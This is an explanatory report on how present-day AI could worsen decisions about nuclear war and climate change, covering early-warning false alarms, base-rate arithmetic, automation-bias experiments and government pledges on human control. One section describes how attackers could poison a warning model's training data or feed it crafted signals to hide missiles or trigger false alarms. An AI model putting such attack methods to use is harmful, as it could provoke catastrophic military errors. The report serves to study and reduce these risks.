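# How present-day AI could worsen decisions on nuclear war and climate change

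## The claim and the two kinds of decision it concerns

Most writing on how artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity concerns systems that match or outdo people at almost everything, pursue their own goals and take control. A smaller body of work argues that present-day AI can make a global catastrophe more likely without taking control, by damaging the information and advice people rely on when they decide whether to fire nuclear weapons or how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Present-day AI here means systems already in use or about to be, whatever their ability. It includes recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos each person sees, usually to hold their attention, as well as chatbots, image generators, weather models and software that sorts satellite data for the military.

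In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its symbolic Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and cited AI and disinformation alongside expiring nuclear treaties and climate change, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). The clock records the judgement of a group of experts rather than a measurement, so the case for including AI has to rest on other evidence.

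### Risks and risk factors

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without destroying it, if the survivors could rebuild.

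An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens the response to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave civilisation standing but could push the countries fighting it to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of worse ones. In the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord suggested measuring a factor by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor were removed, for example if a century without great-power war were guaranteed. The result is in the same units as the risk from asteroids, so the two can be compared. But the results for different factors do not add up to the total risk, because factors overlap, and removing one may reduce the effect of removing another.

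Ord also called this a dangerous way to think. Almost anything people value in a society, such as better schooling, may lower existential risk a little, so people can attach the label to whatever cause they already wanted to work on. The temptation is strong with AI because it affects nearly everything. It is easier to describe how a chatbot could lead to a nuclear war than to show that it adds much risk of one.

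### Where the argument comes from

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied Ord's idea to AI. They had noticed that writers on existential risk mostly assumed a future machine with human-level general intelligence, while writers on the harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and disinformation, rarely asked whether those harms could contribute to the end of civilisation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that certain well-documented effects of AI act as existential risk factors, and that these effects could grow much worse in the coming decade even if nobody builds human-level AI.

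They sorted the effects into two trends. One is a change in power relations. States compete with each other over AI, struggle to regulate technology companies with revenues larger than most national economies, and watch their own citizens with automated face and voice recognition.

The other trend concerns information. Search engines and social media make money from advertising, so their recommender systems learn to hold people's attention, and content that makes people angry does this well. Users see more of what they already agree with, groups grow further apart in their views, and anyone who wants to spread a false story finds a receptive audience. Russia's Internet Research Agency exploited Facebook's feed in this way during its 2016 campaigns. Deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered video, images or audio showing something that did not happen, can deceive people. Their existence also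 lets a politician caught on a genuine recording dismiss it as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe all this as a threat to "the collective decision making capacity of humanity".

They then drew the connections as a graph, with present-day AI at one end, the established sources of existential risk at the other, and AI's effects on power, cybersecurity and social media in between. Coloured arrows show the causal links. On the climate path, AI shapes what circulates on social media, which changes people's collective behaviour, which in turn affects how severe climate change becomes. A second branch passes through politics, where a polarised public elects representatives who refuse to compromise, and laws on hard problems fail to pass.

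The nuclear path instead runs through tension between states. Rivalry over AI turns military, which makes a great-power war and a nuclear first strike more likely. Changes in cybersecurity could add to the danger if one state learns more of its adversary's secrets or guards its own better. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw no arrow from social media to nuclear weapons, although elsewhere in the paper they name nuclear war among the dangers whose severity the public can directly affect. They also don't examine AI's role in advising leaders, and they refer readers to a three-volume study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for the military detail. Their paper therefore supports the climate half of the claim more directly than the nuclear half, which has to rest on evidence about warning systems, military advice and fabricated media.

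AI's energy use adds to emissions, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) links an arms race over AI to nuclear instability. Both routes to these threats are separate from this report's claim, because neither requires anyone to be misinformed or badly advised.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tried a rough ranking by counting arrows in the graph. Relations between states ranked as especially important because they affect five of the six sources of risk, while state surveillance of citizens affects only one. They rightly called such readings "speculative at best", since a count of arrows doesn't show how strong each one is.

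Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could do a great deal to help people devise and coordinate responses to existential risks. They did not aim to weigh the good effects against the bad, and they deliberately kept discussion of the benefits to a minimum. That is a fair way to open a subject, but it means their paper can show ways in which AI might raise existential risk without showing that it does so on balance.

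### The argument in four premises

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not number the steps of their argument. Applied to decisions about nuclear weapons and the climate, it comes to this:

1. Outcomes depend on the quality of the decisions people make.
2. AI already shapes what those people see and what advice they get.
3. On balance, the change is for the worse.
4. The change is large enough to matter.

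The argument needs all four premises. The easiest to grant is that outcomes depend on the quality of decisions, at least for nuclear weapons, where a single order can decide the outcome. Someone could still dispute it. If cheap solar power sets the pace of emission cuts whatever voters believe, false beliefs about the climate do less harm than they seem to. If nuclear-armed states hold back because they fear retaliation, a somewhat worse briefing may change nothing.

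AI clearly influences what voters see, since many of them get their news through recommender systems. Its influence on what nuclear commanders see is harder to establish because governments keep the relevant systems secret.

Most of the disagreement is about whether AI changes these decisions for the worse. The same recommender system can show some users conspiracy theories and others good reporting from a war zone. Software that analyses satellite data might raise some false alarms and expose others. The proper comparison is between people with AI and the same people without it, and leaders and voters made plenty of bad decisions before they had AI. AI could also worsen nuclear decisions while improving climate policy, or the reverse.

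Even if an experiment finds a real effect on what participants believe or whose advice they follow, that effect may be too small to change the chance of a catastrophe enough to matter. Ord's warning about risk factors applies here.

### Why the level of intelligence is not the issue

The argument has no premise about how intelligent the AI is. A recommender system can mislead people about climate change without having any opinion on the subject. It has learned which videos keep people watching, and it will recommend misleading ones if they have that effect.

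Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented their paper in August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and its discussion of information focused largely on recommender systems and deepfakes. Today's models prove research-level mathematics, but the argument still applies because it requires only deployed tools and fallible users, both of which are common. Some readers may think otherwise because they expect such capable systems either to give good advice or to be so dangerous in themselves that misinformed voters no longer matter much. However, a mathematician or a program can check a proof, but not an assessment of what a rival general intends, made from contradictory reports a few hours old, and skill at proofs does not guarantee skill at such assessments. People may also trust a model more when it is right more often, and so examine its remaining mistakes less closely. Meanwhile, older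 and cheaper tools stay in use.

A machine's ability may have little to do with the harm it causes, as a fatal crash in 2018 illustrates. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts that commentators at first blamed the vision system of Uber's self-driving car. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

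### Minutes and decades

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president alone can give the order. Advisers may object, but neither Congress nor the secretary of defence can veto it. Other nuclear-armed states have different arrangements, some with a small council around the leader, but in all of them very few people make the decision.

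Early warning of a missile attack begins when a satellite detects the heat of rocket engines. Ground radars detect the missiles themselves some minutes later. Analysts judge whether the signals show a real attack, officers brief the leader, the leader chooses among prepared plans, and crews carry out the order. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take less than half that time. After detection, analysis and briefing, the leader may have ten minutes or fewer to decide.

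Much of the hurry comes from the option of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after an attack has begun but before it arrives. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so a state that waits may lose them. The United States and Russia both keep the option, but neither has to use it, because their submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate later. A leader who launches on warning relies on information from screens and a few people, and that information can be wrong. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly judged a satellite alarm to be false.

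Those ten minutes would probably follow days or weeks of confrontation, during which leaders would read intelligence, argue with advisers, watch the news and exchange threats. AI could influence them at any stage. It might be part of the software that classifies a signal, or of a decision support system, which gives a human decision-maker assessments or recommended actions but does not act itself. It might also write the summary that a staff officer passes to superiors, or generate the video of a rival's speech that leaders and their staff have just watched.

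Climate policy has no such moment, because how much the world warms depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people emit over time, which results from decades of choices by governments, companies and households. Scientific findings reach governments largely through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies founded in 1988. Every several years, the panel brings together hundreds of scientists to assess published research, but it does none of its own. Government representatives then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and agree on the wording. The resulting summary describes what is likely to happen at different levels of emissions, without prescribing what any country should do.

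Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate target and submits a new one every five years, with no penalty for missing it. In democracies, voters strongly influence climate policy because many measures cost money now and bring benefits later. A government that acts much faster than its public wants can lose office, and its successor can undo the policy.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord drawing the same contrast between nuclear weapons, a classified military technology controlled by a few powerful actors, and climate change, which results from the combined small effects of everyone's choices. In a nuclear crisis, one person's mistaken belief could be enough to cause a launch, and nobody can call back a missile in flight. Mistakes about the climate are easier to correct, and among millions of people some cancel out because people overrate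 the danger as well as underrate it. These mistakes do the most harm when everyone errs in the same direction. AI could have that effect because a handful of recommender systems and chatbots serve a large part of humanity. The harm would come from delayed action, since much of the carbon dioxide released in the meantime would stay in the air for centuries.

Decisions on nuclear war and climate change require different standards of accuracy from AI. An error rate of one in a thousand would be excellent in a chatbot that answers questions about sea level, but alarming in a system that checks for missiles every minute of the year.

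### Three neighbouring ideas

Other writers have described dangers that overlap with this one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to dividing AI's risks into misuse, where a person does harm on purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. A structural risk arises earlier, when a technology changes people's situation so that even competent and well-meaning people face pressure to make dangerous choices. Their historical example is the railway. The trains worked as intended in 1914, but according to one prominent account, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced European powers to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted.

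Their nuclear example concerns the ability to strike back after an attack, on which deterrence depends. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might feel that it had to fire first in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is. The example differs from the argument about decisions because the danger comes from one state knowing more, not from anyone being misled. The accuracy of the information leaders receive is therefore not enough to judge AI's effect on safety.

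*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses "epistemic security" to mean a society's ability to ward off threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. Climate change is one of its examples of a problem that a democracy needs such information to handle. It traces the threats to four developments: adversaries and blunderers can interfere with decisions more easily than in the past, abundant information spreads attention thin, closed communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges them, and people find it harder to judge whether a source deserves their trust. The evidence came from workshops in which experts worked through invented crises, which can reveal how a response might fail but not how often it would. A later report by the think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging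 Technology and Security also used invented crises, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* (2026).

Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2020 report, has since stated the worry more carefully than many who share it. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger asks readers to imagine getting a text message that warns of a nuclear strike on the nearest big city, with no real way to tell whether it is fake. The article grants that good information is easier to make available than ever, and says the difficulty is telling it apart from bad information. *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) bases the case on a rising threshold: the level of epistemic security that a society needs to cope with the crises it faces. The case therefore doesn't depend on the present being dire or the future being much worse. If Seger is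 right, information could improve and still fall short of what the dangers require. Some of the concern would then hold even if AI helps people to judge better, but part of the blame would shift from AI to the growing difficulty of the problems.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways an AI catastrophe might happen. Under the decisive hypothesis, it is one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's example of the second, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and lost rights have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot organise a response, and regional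 conflicts grow into wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could rebuild afterwards, which would have to be true for the collapse to be "existential". The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

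The claim about nuclear and climate decisions only partly fits this picture. Damage to public trust in climate science could accumulate over years, as Kasirzadeh describes. But a leader could launch nuclear weapons in response to a false warning without any such build-up, even at a calm time in a society whose institutions work well. In both cases the catastrophe itself would be nuclear or climatic, and AI would be one of the things that made it more likely.

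## AI in nuclear early warning and the problem of false alarms

A false warning must pass several checks before it can cause a launch. Machines already perform some of these checks and people perform the rest, so the effect of AI depends on which stage a military uses it in.

### From sensor to decision

Early-warning systems detect missiles first with infrared satellites and then with ground radars. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the American equipment as semi-automated, meaning that it detects and tracks possible missiles and human operators interpret the results. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, counts more than 200 components in the American command network and reports that some early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI.

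A person or a computer then has to decide whether the signal comes from a missile, a rocket carrying a satellite or an equipment fault. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile. The software relies on machine learning, so it derives its rules from examples. Agahi also describes a proposal to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

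Once officers believe a missile is real, they still have to assess what it means, since a single launch could be a test, an accident or the start of a war. AI for this task is at the planning stage. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

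Next, officers brief the leader. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that decision support tools may use AI as confidence in the technology grows. Chatbots could informally enter these briefings sooner, because military staff already use them for ordinary work. In spring 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear weapons-related components, and the United States nearly launched an operation to board it, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*.

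The United States has ruled out AI only for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A defence law for the 2025 fiscal year makes it policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use them. Other nuclear-armed states publish much less about their systems.

### How far integration has gone

Informed observers disagree about how quickly AI is entering nuclear operations. In June 2026 the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control, but the department cared more about AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe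 Reviews Are Critical* described integration as already under way in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

Scharre and Depp disagree with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, mostly because the group defines a nuclear system more broadly. Scharre and Depp were asked about the nuclear chain of command, while the Initiative includes everything that might influence a nuclear decision. The Initiative's examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, and it names no nuclear warning system that now depends on advanced AI. Scharre and Depp are the better guide to whether nuclear warning systems depend on advanced AI today.

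But the Pentagon's favoured uses matter for nuclear decisions too. Leaders use intelligence analysis to judge whether an alarm makes sense, for instance by checking whether the other side has sent its submarines to sea or moved its leaders to shelters. A military could therefore leave AI out of its warning network and still rely on it to interpret a warning. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) reports a similar point from Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, who said that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch.

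### Two alarms that people overruled

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a massive Soviet missile attack, reportedly with 99.9% certainty. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. The computer had no data on the whereabouts of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but officers at the North American air defence command knew he was in New York, which made an attack seem unlikely.

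In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alarm indicating five American missiles. He thought the United States was unlikely to begin a nuclear war with so few, and he knew that the satellite system was new and little tested, so he did not report an attack. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts that sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for ignoring procedure.

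Both stories show the value of people who can draw on knowledge from outside the sensor data. They are weaker evidence against AI than they first appear, because the moon and the sun move predictably and better software might have prevented the original technical errors. No one knows what would have happened if Petrov had passed the warning on, since other officers and then the Soviet leaders would still have had to believe it.

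### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. What matters is the base rate, which is how often an attack happens at all, before anyone considers the alarm. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then

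chance that an alarm is real = (*d* × *p*) ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose the daily chance of an attack is one in a million, and the system detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm per thousand days. Over a billion days, it would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about a million false alarms, so about 0.1% of its alarms would be real. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which changes one assumption at a time.

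| Case | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | about 0.1% |
| The system detects every attack | about 0.1% |
| False alarms fall tenfold | about 1% |
| Two independent systems raise the alarm on the same day | about 50% |
| The daily chance of an attack is one in a hundred | about 91% |

Better detection hardly helps, because missed attacks were never the main source of error. Cutting false alarms tenfold raises the chance that an alarm is real only from 0.1% to 1%, but it also means that alarms would come about once in 27 years rather than once in three. Leaders would then face far fewer occasions for a disastrous mistake, although officers might trust each remaining alarm more. Adding a second system that fails for different reasons helps most, which is why the United States looks for confirmation from both satellites and radar.

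In the last row of the table, which represents a severe crisis, an alarm is probably real even though the equipment is no better. A leader therefore needs an accurate estimate of the chance of attack as well as a reliable sensor. If the true daily chance of attack were one in 100,000 but the leader believed it was one in 100, the leader would think an alarm was 91% likely to be real when the correct figure was about 1%.

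The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials supplied it mainly with data that fitted their existing belief in American aggression, which would bias its output even if every sensor worked correctly. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a later US intelligence review that found this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

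### What could go wrong with AI in the system

Machine learning needs examples, and there are none of a real nuclear attack. This shortage is less serious for detecting launches, because engineers can train a detector on decades of test launches and space launches, and simulate many launches at once. They have much less to work with when training software to assess whether a launch is hostile. Messmer argues that nuclear crises are rare and depend on the history and habits of the states involved, so a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. Agahi likewise expects AI to be better at detecting a launch than at judging the intention behind it.

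New weapons create a similar difficulty for detection. Russia is developing nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones and hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets instead of following a predictable arc. Software that compares each object with known missiles has no good match for a weapon that is not in its data. It might ignore the weapon or misclassify it, possibly with high stated confidence.

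Someone could also deceive the system. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, an attacker could corrupt the data from which a model learns or feed it signals designed to make it err. An attacking state would normally do this to hide its missiles, so that the system misses a real attack. But a third party that wanted two rivals to fight might try to create a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz note that disconnecting the network from the internet gives only partial protection, since the Stuxnet computer worm damaged an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. They also cite a series of war games in which many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network did so.

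Finally, operators may be unable to check the output in the time they have. An older program follows written rules, so an engineer can trace why it gave a certain answer. A neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, reaches its answer through a huge number of learned numerical values that no operator can inspect during an alert. Human supervision has also failed in conventional war. In 2003, operators overseeing American Patriot air defence batteries did not stop them from shooting down several friendly aircraft.

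### The case for using AI

Some people who have worked on nuclear policy believe that keeping AI out of early warning would be more dangerous than using it. Chris McGuire, a former US official who helped shape American policy on the subject, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that banning AI from all of nuclear command and control would be "profoundly wrong". McGuire wants AI throughout the warning network but thinks the president should still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

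The argument for using AI in early warning is that satellites, radars and other sources produce more data than analysts can examine in a few minutes, and some of the unread data could show that an alarm is false. Software that combines these sources could almost immediately check a satellite's report against radar data, recent troop movements and the known schedule of test flights. The arithmetic of base rates supports combining sources, since independent evidence raises the reliability of an alarm far more than a better single sensor does.

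AI could also monitor the warning equipment. Agahi points out that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, and that software can look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a fault. An operator who learned within seconds that a satellite was malfunctioning would not need the nerve to disobey procedure, as the Soviet officer Petrov did in 1983. Relying on officers to do that is a poor safeguard.

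Software that analyzes warnings faster would give leaders more time to question them or telephone the other side. Saving two minutes would give a leader who has ten minutes a fifth more time. Better warning might also reduce the pressure to fire early. A state that trusts its sensors to detect a real attack has less reason to act on a doubtful signal, and its enemy has less hope of a successful surprise attack.

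These are good reasons to use AI for detection and classification, where engineers have launches to learn from and can measure errors. They are less convincing for assessment. The benefits also depend on design. If a single model merges satellite and radar data into one verdict, an error in the model can affect how both are read, and officers lose the independent check that a second source provides. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) recommends several models trained on different data, sources that do not use AI at all, and a warning system that still works when the AI is switched off.

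It is also uncertain whether leaders would get the extra minutes, because a military could use faster analysis to respond sooner. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science have written that AI could cut the American decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies reported in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is a forecast by researchers in a rival military, and no measurement of an American system supports it. But if Chinese planners believe it, they may prepare to act faster too.

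### What governments have promised

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will or should control the use of nuclear weapons. The United States did so in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, and Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year. China made a similar statement with the United States in November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met. India told a United Nations meeting on 19 October 2026 that it supported the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

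These promises differ in scope. The 2022 American text keeps a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", so it also covers preparing advice. The simpler statement with China concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that the statement was too slight to call an agreement but showed that both governments had the same intent. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that no official talks followed.

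A president could keep such a promise and still act on a false warning that AI had classified, confirmed and summarised. Even the broader American wording requires only that a human take part in informing the president. An officer who forwards an assessment without the time or means to check it meets that requirement. The promises do not address how often people in this position notice a machine's mistake, which is a question for experiments on trust in automated advice.

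Presidents Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must be involved before any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). As Bessent described it, the rule covers more than nuclear weapons but still concerns who starts an operation. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps for managing them (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

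In resolution 80/23, adopted in December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This covers the warning network as well as the launch order. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that the nuclear weapon states all either opposed the resolution or abstained. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia both voted against the text in a committee of the Assembly a month earlier.

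These governments generally resist outside regulation of their arsenals, so their votes do not show that they want machines to launch their weapons. The United States also objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to global control of the technology. Still, the votes suggest that governments find it easier to promise that a human will decide than to accept rules for the systems that inform the decision. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reports that on 4 December 2026, 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons again called for human control of these weapons, at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend.

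### Fail-safe reviews

A government can examine its own systems without waiting for a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that every nuclear-armed state conduct periodic fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent examinations of how well the state has protected its nuclear systems against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It wants these reviews to cover AI.

AI makes such reviews more necessary but also harder. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central to decisions, and that tests could show whether a technology was reliable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that these assumptions still hold. A developer may update a model between reviews. Reviewers who look only at the warning network would also miss a chatbot that an intelligence analyst uses several steps earlier.

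The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that testers could measure how often a model invents information under realistic conditions, attack it as an enemy might, and observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also suggests stricter standards for early warning and decision support than for a model that predicts, for example, how warheads age. Such tests would give a government better evidence than a general promise of human control, though secrecy would prevent rivals from seeing the results and being reassured by them.

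### Reasons to launch faster, or automatically

AI could also change what leaders believe they would lose by waiting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry about AI that tracks missiles and submarines, and Stanciuc describes studies in China that express a similar fear that American AI could help to find, track and destroy the country's missiles. La Nouvelle Tribune cautions that the reporting does not show that AI can already locate them, especially the mobile or hidden ones. But a leader's belief that it can may be enough to do harm, because it makes launch on warning more tempting, which makes a false alarm more dangerous even if the sensors have not changed. A leader who believes this may also build more weapons.

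Fear of a first strike has already led the Soviet Union to automate part of its nuclear response. Its system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the Soviet leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who still had to act. Because the system waited for an actual explosion, it could have made false alarms less dangerous, since leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait before responding to a warning. Some American writers have called for a similar system in the United States.

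Schwartz and Horowitz investigated a more aggressive use, automating nuclear launch to make threats more believable. A threat to fire nuclear weapons at a country that can fire back is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. If a computer will fire automatically, the threat no longer depends on the leader's willingness to die. Similarly, a driver speeding towards another car might throw the steering wheel out of the window to make the other driver swerve.

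In a test of this idea, British participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and was warning NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. Everyone first read a vague threat, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either Putin would make the final decision or an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In the first study, with 800 members of the public, participants rated Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely when the threat was automated. Of those who read the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 11% of those who read the threat under human control.

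A later study presented both the automated and the ordinary threat to 117 members of the British parliament, whose responses matter more because they are closer to real decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarize the results in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. The automated threat made members nine percentage points more likely to support backing down, but on average they did not consider it more believable than the ordinary threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and preferred not to take the chance. They call the effects "meaningful but modest".

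The experiment probably makes automation look more useful than it would be. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this without revealing how the system worked, and would have an obvious reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to use such a system, and they propose a treaty against it.

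An error in a fully automatic launch system would do far more harm than one in an ordinary warning system. At an illustrative rate of one false alarm per thousand days, a fully automatic system left on for a month would have about a 3% chance of launching by mistake, and no officer would be in a position to question the alarm.

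## How people weigh machine advice in a crisis

Governments that promise human control of nuclear weapons rely on people to notice when a machine is wrong. But people can show automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. They can also reject advice that is right, which is called algorithm aversion.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert came. Errors of commission at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches, because users of a faulty accounting system trusted its figures despite substantial evidence against them. Errors of omission are common in partly self-driving cars.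 In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

In nuclear early warning, an officer makes an error of commission by reporting a false alarm as a real attack, and an error of omission by overlooking an attack because the system gives no alert. Petrov's dismissal of the 1983 alarm would have been algorithm aversion if the missiles had been real. These errors are not equally serious, since the United States or Russia could probably still retaliate after ignoring a true warning but could not take back a launch.

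People can become less careful when a machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. The likely reason is that people who repeatedly check a machine and find nothing wrong learn that checking is a waste of effort.

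A more reliable machine can be safer even when its users check it less. Suppose one machine errs once in ten uses and its users catch nine in ten errors, while another errs once in a thousand uses and its users never check it. The first machine's users miss one error per hundred uses, compared with one per thousand for the second. The second machine is the better choice for most work, but its users miss every error it makes, and in nuclear warning a single missed error could start a war.

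### An experiment modelled on Petrov's alarm

Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, describes an undergraduate thesis experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each participant read descriptions of five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. Every crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, some reassuring and some ominous, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean a switch to secure channels before an attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

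Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military material, but Tao had set its contents in advance. The assessment drew only on the same 25 indicators, so it gave participants no new information.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In one group, the AI's assessments roughly matched the outcome all four times, while in another the AI once gave an unreasonably high risk for a quiet situation. In the fifth crisis, which served as the test, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

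| Group | Share who launched a pre-emptive strike |
|---|---|
| AI that had been right four times | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |
| No AI | 8.8% |

People with the trusted AI launched more than three times as often as people without AI. They also raised their own estimates of the danger, despite seeing data to the contrary. The effect disappeared among those who had seen the AI fail.

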